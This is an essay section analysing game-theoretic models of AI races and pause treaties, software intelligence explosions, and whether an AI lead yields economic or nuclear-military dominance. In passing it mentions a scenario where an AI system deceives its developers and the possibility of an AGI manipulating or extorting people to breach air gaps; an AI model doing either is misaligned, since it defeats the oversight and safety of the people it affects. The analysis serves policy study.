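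### Can one state reduce the danger by holding back?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, no catastrophe is bad enough to stop it. In this model the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost *I*. With probability *q* the system is safe and produces a value *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Going first beats letting the rival go first when

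*V* > *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*q*].

*D* has dropped out, because a state suffers it equally whether it deploys the unsafe system or its rival does.

For example, let *I* be 10, *q* be 0.5 and *D* be 100, with nothing for the loser. A state would rather go first once *V* exceeds 20, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 120. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", in which a state deploys at an expected loss because it thinks its rival otherwise would. Making *D* larger only widens this region. Sharing the prize raises the threshold for going first from 20 to 40 if the loser gets a quarter of the value, and to 100 if the loser gets 40%. But it also leaves less for the winner, so *V* must be higher before deployment has a positive expected value. In this example, the region disappears only once the loser's share passes about 45%. With an even split, no value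 of *V* gives a state a reason to go first.

Tan contrasts this with the RAND result and explains the difference by timing, since Abraham and colleagues study states that can still choose whether to race. That seems right, but the two models are more alike than the contrast suggests, because the harm from haste also no longer affects RAND's comparison once the rival accelerates. Both models assume that the danger is the same whichever state wins. Roussel and colleagues assume that it depends on how careful the winner was, so a cautious state that happens to win prevents a catastrophe. That is why their threshold for pausing alone is high but finite, at 8.9.

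In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), one firm's caution has more effect on the risk. Two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety, so if the leader pauses, the risk stops growing until the other firm catches up. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint between equal firms is not. At intermediate levels, both are possible. When the danger is high, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, which is the opposite of Tan's result.

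In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies compete with no finish line, so neither can gain a decisive lead. They still race when they see little danger in doing so. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China. If it does, a small prize may not be enough to keep the two countries from racing.

A government that expects to suffer in any catastrophe will hold back only if it also thinks its restraint would make the catastrophe less likely. An agreement can give it reason to think so, because if each state stops only while the other does, one state's decision affects what both of them build.

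### How decisive a lead has to be

The models so far give the winner a prize without specifying how large a lead it needs. Two papers from November 2026 by the economist Li Gan treat the required lead as a separate quantity.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories competing for a commercial prize. In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. The laboratories then put half their computing power into research that makes AI more capable. They take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

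| How much arriving early matters | Computing power spent on research | Months taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Not at all | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |

The speed of the race depends heavily on how decisive a lead is, even though the prize is worth the same in every row. But Gan chose the baseline sensitivity so that the model would reproduce laboratories spending half their computing power on research, and the 18 months and the 75% come from another group's scenario. The table therefore shows how the incentive works and isn't a forecast.

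*Agreements Have a Clock*, discussed earlier, applies the same idea to two countries that have agreed to pause. If they are equally capable, how long the agreement can last depends on how long a lead a cheater would need to gain a decisive advantage. If a six-month lead is enough, no amount of monitoring that both countries would pay for can sustain the agreement. If the cheater needs a nine-month lead, cooperation can last until about month 6 of the pause. It can last until month 12 if the cheater needs a 12-month lead, and until month 23 if the cheater needs an 18-month lead.

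The agreement becomes harder to sustain over time because computing power keeps growing during the pause. A secret project that starts later has more computing power, so it builds the same lead faster and inspectors have less time to find it. Cheaper monitoring helps considerably. By the paper's formula, halving the cost of monitoring would let an agreement last about 11 months even if a six-month lead were decisive.

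The paper treats the value of control as a separate parameter and sets it at 4, where survival without control is worth 1. It has no evidence for that choice, so other values are worth testing. Under the paper's payoffs, breaking out is no better than complying when control is worth 2. The chance of detection needed to deter a breakout is 32% when control is worth 4, 50% at 8 and 62% at 20, and it never exceeds 70%, however valuable control becomes. It levels off because a country that complies expects to keep half of the control, and that half also becomes more valuable. Deterring a country that expected nothing from complying would require near-certain detection. How a treaty divides the eventual benefits may therefore matter about as much as how well it detects cheating.

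### What happens when the assumptions change

In most of these models, the agreement affects who gets advanced AI first and how safely, but not whether anyone gets it. RAND assumes that one country will develop AGI, and in the Roussel model somebody still wins after a mutual pause. Suppose instead that a pause means nobody builds superintelligence, and that a state which races alone is certain to get it. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, regardless of the winner's advantage. If life without superintelligence is worth 0.5 on the model's scale, a state gains by cheating as long as *C* is below 2.3. If it is worth nothing, the threshold is 5.7.

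If rivals would soon catch up with the leader, a state has less to fear from a rival that cheats, but it may still want superintelligence for its own economy, which a lasting halt would prevent. Slow adoption, by contrast, reduces both what the winner gets and the gap between winner and loser, so it weakens both the temptation to cheat and the fear that a rival will.

The 15% risk is also an assumption, which Roussel and colleagues base loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk were 5%, a state equal to its rival in a winner-takes-all race would keep a mutual pause only if *C* were above 2.9. At 30%, a *C* of 0.6 would be enough. Treating the risk as fixed may exaggerate how much it restrains a state with a large lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes this problem in its own model, where a high enough chance of doom deters even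 a state that is sure to win from defecting. In practice such a state could slow down, spend part of its lead on safety and still win.

Most of the models treat the two sides as equals, and dropping that assumption changes the Roussel results considerably. In a winner-takes-all race with a *C* of 2 and a *σ* of 0.1, two equal states can sustain a pause if they trust each other. Suppose instead that one state has a modest lead and would win 73% of the time if both chose the same policy. The laggard would get little out of a mutual pause, so it races, and the leader responds by racing too. If the lead is large enough to raise that figure to 88%, the leader pauses because it will probably win even if the laggard races, and the laggard races alone.

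In Roussel and colleagues' model, an agreement is easiest between equals. *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests the reverse. In its main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, because it learns much of what it knows from the leader and has less to learn as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues leave out the time it takes to detect and respond to a violation. Neither result reliably shows whether parity between the United States and China would help. In both models, a state that expects to do badly in an open race is harder to hold to a pause. If the leader would take 55% of the control in a contested race instead of 50%, the agreement in Gan's example can last only until month 10.8 instead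 of month 18.9.

None of the models from Armstrong, RAND and Roussel includes a penalty for breaking a treaty, but it is easy to add one to RAND's. With a *c* of 10 and an *x* of 0.2, a country that accelerates alone gains 17 when second place is worth 10, which makes the prize for coming first 90. An expected penalty of 17 would deter it. When second place is worth 80, the prize is smaller and the country loses 4 by accelerating, so no penalty is needed. If other states can punish the violator only when it fails to come first, which happens a fifth of the time, the penalty has to be 85 with the large prize, nearly as much as the prize itself. If the violator's government also sees no danger in haste, the penalty has to be 135 with the large prize and 30 with the small one.

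Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same prize, and note that different perceptions would change the game. Suppose one government thinks second place is worth 80 and the other thinks it is worth 10, and haste lowers either country's payoff by 10. The first government would keep an agreement if its partner did, but the second would break it even if it were sure that its partner would comply. If the first government knows this, its best reply is to accelerate as well, although it still thinks the prize is small.

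## How could a lead of a few months in AI research become decisive?

A government that thinks second place is worth little usually believes that progress will speed up once AI systems do AI research. The leader would then make advances in months that used to take years, so a rival only a few months behind may be far less capable.

### From Bostrom to *AI 2027*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the basic mechanism. In this account, an AI system improves at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it divided by its *recalcitrance*, or how hard it is to improve. At first people supply most of the effort. Past a crossover point the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Whether a single project wins outright then depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with that project's lead over the others. The argument was abstract, and Bostrom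 had little data on how recalcitrant AI systems would be.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the argument in 2024 to the systems that companies were building. Aschenbrenner expected that a company with one automated researcher could run millions of copies, which would make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. A few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Aschenbrenner argued that arms control would be extremely unstable, at least when superintelligence first came within reach, because breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and the reward too large. Aschenbrenner also thought the American lead was unsafe, because security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal an automated researcher and start its own intelligence explosion.

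*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes month by month how a short lead could become decisive. It measures AI's effect on research with a *progress multiplier*, the number of months of ordinary algorithmic progress that a developer makes in one month with AI's help. In March 2027, a fictional American company automates coding with a huge number of AI agents, but its multiplier reaches only 4 because other parts of research are bottlenecks. By the autumn, its systems are better at AI research than any human, and the multiplier is about 50. China has stolen an earlier model and is about two months behind, which at that multiplier is worth about eight years of ordinary progress. When the company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it, the main argument for continuing is that China is so close.

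Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that whether a lead is decisive depends on the gap in capability, because no level of AI automatically makes a country supreme if it gets there a week before its rival. If the follower's systems are always nearly as good as the leader's, the follower probably won't lose its independence.

### What a three-month lead is worth

A lead of a few months creates a larger capability gap when capability is growing faster. If capability doubles every *D* months, a state that is *L* months ahead is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as its rival.

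| Capability doubles every | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times | 1.41 times |
| 7 months | 1.35 times | 1.81 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

The seven-month row matches a measured trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) rates tasks by how long they take human professionals. It found that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years.

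The same formula applies to a secret violation. Suppose two states are equally capable when the limits take effect, and one then trains in secret for six months while the other makes no progress. The cheater ends up 1.8 times as capable as the other state if capability doubles every seven months, and 64 times as capable if it doubles monthly by then.

These ratios depend on what is doubling. A system that can complete tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as useful to a general or a drug company. The formula also assumes a constant growth rate. If progress is speeding up, the leader speeds up first, and the follower's disadvantage grows even though it is still three months behind.

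### The software feedback loop

Progress in AI comes from better software and more computing power. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so a sudden acceleration would probably have to come from software. Better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, or more capable ones, which then find still better algorithms.

But new ideas tend to get harder to find. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask which effect would be stronger once AI does all the research. The answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, even with no new chips, and slows if *r* is below 1.

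To double software efficiency again, researchers must multiply the total effort to date by 2^(1/*r*). But the last doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers that the chips can run, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the one before. When *r* is greater than 1, this factor is less than 1 and each doubling is faster than the last.

The next table uses this rule to compare two states with the same chips. The first doubling takes three months, an invented figure, and the follower goes through the same steps as the leader, but three months later.

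| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Months until the leader's tenth doubling | Leader's advantage at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 74 | 1.15 times |
| 1 | the same | 30 | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 | 6 times |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 | 108 times |

With an *r* of 0.8, a three-month lead matters less and less. With an *r* of 2, it leaves the follower hopelessly behind within a year. Two governments could therefore accept the whole mechanism, expect the same three-month lead, and still disagree completely about the prize because they disagree about *r*. (For any *r* above 1, the rule also implies infinite efficiency after a finite time, so it must fail somewhere. Nobody knows how far away the limits are.)

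Eth and Davidson infer *r* from past gains in the efficiency of AI software and conclude that it is probably above 1, though the data are thin. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden use a central estimate of 1.2 for *r* and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table. They estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten.

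### The shortage of computing power

The best-known objection to this argument is that AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If a laboratory had a million automated researchers but no additional chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. Progress would then depend mainly on how fast the supply of chips grew, and a secret project with few chips would gain little from automated researchers.

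The feedback loop creates a shortage of computing power for experiments, but it also relieves some of that shortage. Better algorithms let many experiments run on less of it, and better researchers need fewer experiments. Nobody has measured well how far extra research labour can substitute for computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that one attempt to estimate this was inconclusive.

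Cunningham and colleagues also describe two reasons why a state that starts the loop might gain less than it hoped. First, AI might speed up only some parts of research. If training a model requires two processes and AI makes only one of them cheaper, the total cost can never fall below the cost of the other. Second, some improvements have a limit. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress would then speed up only until the easy improvements ran out.

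The other possibility is a narrow acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not much better at anything else, perhaps because other fields lack the necessary data. A state could then be far ahead on AI research benchmarks but only slightly ahead in the things it wanted AI for.

To judge whether the loop already sustains itself, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into a single score. They calculate that an extra point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They estimate from the speed-ups AI engineers report that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. On this estimate, the loop exists but is too weak to sustain an acceleration. They call the calculation rough and think the loop is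 getting stronger.

### Whether a slow takeoff is enough

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued that a lead could be decisive even without a sudden explosion in AI capabilities. He started from a slow takeoff scenario that he attributed to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI's effect resembles the Industrial Revolution but happens 10 to 100 times faster. If a country 30 years ahead of its rivals during the Industrial Revolution could have dominated them, the equivalent lead would be three years at 10 times the speed and less than four months at 100 times. Leads of that size are common in technology, so followers might be unable to catch up in time even if they could see the takeoff happening.

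One objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that leads may shrink as progress accelerates. If AI makes invention ten times faster, it may also make copying, reverse engineering and espionage ten times faster. An ordinary lead of three years would then shrink to less than four months. The argument works only if the time rivals need to catch up shrinks less than the time needed for new inventions. This seems to me to be the crux, and the record of how closely AI developers follow one another provides some evidence on it.

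Another objection is that a leader that keeps its discoveries secret gives up the income from selling them, while its rivals can trade with one another and grow. A company might lose its lead this way, although a government could decide to accept the lost income. Christiano has also argued that developers will be able to put new AI products to use very quickly, so the whole economy should visibly speed up before any one project gets too far ahead to catch. Kokotajlo found this argument helpful but was not persuaded, because a project might gain a decisive position much faster than the world economy can absorb a new technology.

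### What the 2026 measurements show

By late 2026 researchers could measure parts of the loop directly. OpenAI's reported 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours averages over very uneven abilities. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

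People were also still closely involved. In its September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks in the four- to eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. It used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks with a clear outcome. By mid-August the agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. The loop had begun in the sense that AI was doing a great deal of the work that produces better AI, but it still depended on people at many points, which limits its speed. If agents did four-fifths of the work instantly and the remaining fifth took as long as before, research would be only five times as fast.

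Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a November report on Anthropic by the research group METR. METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. At twice the pace, a three-month lead covers as much progress as a six-month lead did before.

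In a pseudonymous LessWrong forum post, *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) argues that OpenAI's November data is evidence against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding agents had risen about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 reasons that if AI were doubling the pace of research at Anthropic, something similar should be visible at OpenAI. This is a fair point, but a shortage of chips could limit the number of experiments while their quality improved.

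*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured that quality using eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. The AI system under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one H100, a widely used AI chip, for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

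The main measure compares the computing time an expert and an AI system need to reach the same result. If the expert needs 40 hours and the system needs 20, the system scores 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The best systems' scores had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This weakens the objection based on scarce computing power, since a laboratory that halves the computing time it needs by choosing better experiments can reach the same result twice as fast on the same chips.

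The value of a lead also depends heavily on how progress is measured. If efficiency doubles every three months, a three-month lead makes a state twice as efficient as its rival. But Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the final results, ignoring how much computing time they took. That measure doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration, so the same lead would give a state an advantage of only about 15%.

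The problems in TasteVal were easier than real research in that every attempt received a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from two systems on four of the problems, the systems' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the systems' final submissions and found none with a genuinely new component. The human experts' submissions had none either, so this finding is better evidence about what the problems required than about a difference between AI and people.

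Judging which research to pursue is still hard for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement, and other researchers would agree an estimated 77% of the time.

These results are reasonably consistent: AI now improves existing methods very efficiently when it has a clear measure of success, but there is much less evidence that it can invent methods or choose problems well. Whether that is enough for acceleration to sustain itself depends on how much of the remaining work still needs people. Jaffe and Sherburn added their result to Cunningham and colleagues' model and found that progress would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions if AI directed every experiment and the laboratory spent nothing on human researchers.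 If a third of the budget still went to people, progress would sustain itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

The last part of automation may therefore matter far more than the earlier parts, which is another reason the temptation to cheat could peak around when the research-automation trigger fires.

Forecasts are sensitive to the same uncertainty. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured trend into the AI Futures Model, by Kokotajlo and others. The estimated chance that better choice of experiments would by itself make progress accelerate without limit rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes the trend continues and AI gets better at choosing problems just as quickly.

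METR's report on Anthropic has already led many people to shorten their AI timelines, according to Mowshowitz. A government could shorten its own just as quickly, and it might do so after signing an agreement when the gains from an AI lead looked small.

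## Would a lead in AI turn into economic or military dominance?

A government with much more capable AI than its rival would still have to turn that advantage into wealth or military force before it could dominate anyone. Meanwhile, other states could copy the technology, adapt to it or attack the leading state. The longer this takes, the longer other states can punish a government for violating an agreement.

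### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A state that leads in AI might become dominant without fighting anybody. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from the research nonprofit Forethought, Davidson asks whether such a state could end up producing more than 99% of the world's output by growing faster than everyone else.

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same exponential rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output, which would pay for still more workers. In Davidson's model, output follows a hyperbolic equation,

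*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that sets how strongly size feeds growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

The table follows two economies that neither trade with nor copy from each other. They initially grow at 6% and 4% a year, based on an invented value of *k*.

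| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The equation reaches infinite output two months later, so it must fail at some point. Davidson thinks one country could pull this far ahead only if output doubled every couple of years, and that mature technology might allow doubling within weeks. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

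Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away, because countries that trade with one another grow roughly as a single economy. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, cut itself off, the other countries could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. With the same *k* as before, the American share would fall from 25% to under 5% in 12 years. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

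Davidson thinks an AI lead might give the United States economic dominance. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would put the American share at about 70%. (If American output, now about a quarter of the world's, grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would be 73%. The share itself could not rise eightfold.) One precedent is weak evidence, and Britain's rivals later industrialized too. But the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could start with a majority without any such rise.

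The equation also gives every country the same *k*, although a state that had just broken an agreement to get ahead would presumably have better technology than the others. Better technology can make up for smaller size, so a state with a quarter of world output grows faster than a bloc of all the others if its *k* is more than three times theirs.

A trade embargo is a serious penalty for a violator that is small and only slightly ahead, because it would fall behind outside the bloc. But a violator that has already passed the threshold could withstand being cut off. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Each country's share of world output would stay the same, and an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months.

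### Whether the leader could stop others from copying it

Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection that the leader has to invent each technology while others can copy it. AI might even encourage this copying. Abundant AI is most valuable when combined with factories, raw materials and manual labor, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI companies would compete to sell their services to German manufacturers, who would then build the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block some of American companies' most profitable sales, and might lose the business to China.

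Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. The most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try. Members of a coalition would have some reason to hesitate, because if 51 equal partners can leave 49 others behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold them together.

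Even a temporary economic lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Far more energy is available there than on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's output. But it is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of those resources, especially if other countries saw what it was doing.

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a head start of years, or perhaps only months, in an intelligence explosion. If only one country has superintelligence, it may invent things 100 times as fast as normal, while engineers elsewhere would still take months to reverse-engineer a product, which would be obsolete by then. Leaks would also stop, because no human would know the important secrets. Davidson answered that AI speeds up copying too, an objection also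 raised against Kokotajlo's earlier essay. The followers would have their own AI, and perhaps the leader's as well.

They came closer to agreeing as the exchange went on. Davidson accepted that with a six-month lead in a very fast software explosion, copying might well be too slow. They still disagreed about how quickly the leader could build physical capital, such as factories and robots, before others matched its AI. Suppose the leader starts with a quarter of the world's physical capital and has six months. If its capital doubles once a year while everyone else's stands still, its share rises only to 32%. To pass half, it would need a doubling time of under four months, and a country that starts with 5% would need one of about six weeks. Davidson had estimated a doubling time of around a year soon after AGI, but later thought that a software explosion could make it considerably shorter.

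Nobody has good evidence about how quickly an economy run by robots would double in size, so Kokotajlo's version is hard to rule out. But it assumes that nobody attacks the leader or imposes a very strong embargo or blockade. Those are roughly the penalties other states would consider if the leader had got ahead by breaking a treaty.

### How AI might produce military dominance

Kokotajlo also argued that at 100 times the normal pace of progress, a six-month lead is worth about 50 years of military technology. Several other writers have suggested what a state might do with such an advantage. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes a possible "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences, disable an enemy's command systems and generally outperform whatever the enemy had.

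Advocates of AGI have claimed that it could bring offensive military and cyber power that no other state could resist, defences good enough to stop a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and propaganda tools that could reshape a rival's politics. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists these claims in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

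Most of this matters much less against the United States or China if the country under attack can still destroy the attacker's cities. For this reason, LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, considers nuclear deterrence a more important part of the race than AGI itself.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Fearon argues in the same collection that AGI is unlikely to do this. A state would need a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons, or a near-perfect defence against any that survived.

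A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same moment. A state that could destroy any one submarine with 99% reliability would still have about a one-in-ten chance of missing at least one out of ten. Nobody could rehearse the full attack, so even a very intelligent system would struggle to estimate how likely it was to work. The defender could make the attack harder by using cheap decoys or moving its weapons at random.

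A missile shield has similar problems. The attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. A bomb also does not have to arrive by missile. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

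A cyberattack looks more promising because one flaw might affect a whole force at once, in which case the submarine calculation no longer applies. But a disabled command system would probably recover, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government first. Fearon expects states to separate their nuclear systems from outside networks more strictly, and to back up encrypted messages with printed tables of random codes.

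North Korea shows how much protection a modest nuclear arsenal gives. Its economy is tiny compared with those of the United States, China or South Korea, yet no large power can safely invade it, and the United States, for all its wealth, has not persuaded its government to give up its weapons. Fearon compares war between conventional powers to wrestling, in which the stronger side can throw the weaker. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The state that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much poorer. A country whose economy had outgrown the rest of the world's would therefore still have limited power to coerce a nuclear state.

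*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank FAI, makes the opposite case. Military planners have long studied ways to cripple an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them, and a large enough gap in AI might make such plans attractive again.

Fearon's argument is stronger if the defender has time to respond. He accepts that AGI could make a first strike against existing forces more likely to succeed, and that the speed of the defender's response would depend on politics and organization. But the attacker faces delays too, since it has to build the sensors and missiles its AI designs. Violating an agreement in secret would help the attacker, because defenders can hardly respond to a program they haven't noticed. Even so, a government would have to risk its cities on an untested plan, and Fearon thinks few leaders would see enough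 to gain to justify that risk.

### Smaller military gains

AI could still bring considerable advantages in wars that don't threaten a nuclear state's survival. Fearon's example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting might help China disable American forces in the region early on. He guesses that AGI will favour defenders once both sides have it, because an attacker has to cross open ground, which better surveillance makes more dangerous.

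Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, another Perry World House paper, gives two reasons to expect fairly small gains for the first state to use AGI in war. First, competent opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist will often lose. Second, an AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on a brilliant deception, and the German forces could have been encircled if the Allied generals had understood it sooner.

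Opponents also adapt. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple nets. Any system that works very well becomes the enemy's main target, so an army that relied on AI would have to keep replacing its equipment, and the rate at which factories could produce replacements would limit how much it could do.

Weisiger goes too far in suggesting that AGI would have no reliable way past an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. The Stuxnet malware reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. Fearon raises the possibility that an AGI might manipulate or extort people with access, and has no good answer to it. Still, breaching an air gap falls far short of disabling every important system in a country at once.

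Inventing something first and using it well also require different strengths. Fearon suspects that the largest military benefits will go to whichever state best reorganizes its defence industry, which depends on its government and society at least as much as on its AI. Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first if they expected China to put it to better use. A government that expected this would have less reason to break an agreement to reach AGI first, though it would still want to steal the results.

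### How far ahead the winner would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), like Delaney, argue in *Against racing to AGI* that dominance probably depends on the gap in capability rather than on who first reaches a particular level of AI. They also cite historical work by Ding and Dafoe, who argue that military strength depends mainly on having many of the most important weapons. Better AI can increase the supply of those weapons only as fast as factories can build them.

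The follower can also try to keep the gap small by stealing the leading model, or by sabotaging or bombing the leader's data centers. Jacob Stokes's report *Superpowers and AGI*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power through AGI. Stokes has urged American agencies to start preparing for extreme measures to stop China from achieving AGI, including military strikes on Chinese data centers. If Beijing takes such threats seriously, it should expect to gain less from reaching AGI first, because the United States might attack before China could use its lead.

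Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts about dominance in a payoff table. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. On the view they criticize, a state that races while its rival holds back gets 4, but they lower this to 3 because dominance is uncertain. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

This is true only in a narrow sense. If the rival holds back, the state now gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing therefore loses it nothing, and it has a reason to race unless it is certain its rival will hold back. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 2.5 instead, a state should hold back once it thought there was at least a two-thirds chance that its rival would too. Moderate doubts about dominance may therefore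 not be enough to make restraint attractive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also rely on deterrence and cooperation to make racing less likely.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had been testing unreleased AI models and had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. A state that secretly found such weaknesses might be able to read its rivals' messages or enter their systems, so the case is a useful test of how long an advantage from AI lasts.

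Its size is hard to judge, because the companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They told the American government promptly and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. But the National Security Agency (NSA) described the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computers, as "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, in a notice quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. A statement by three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat, and Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be right if the attacks are still slow or expensive to carry out.

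Neither company would have been the only one with the discovery for long, since both made it within recent months. This supports the view that developers at about the same level find similar things at about the same time. But both companies are American and have withheld their exact timelines, so outsiders can't tell how far apart the two discoveries were or how far behind a Chinese laboratory might be.

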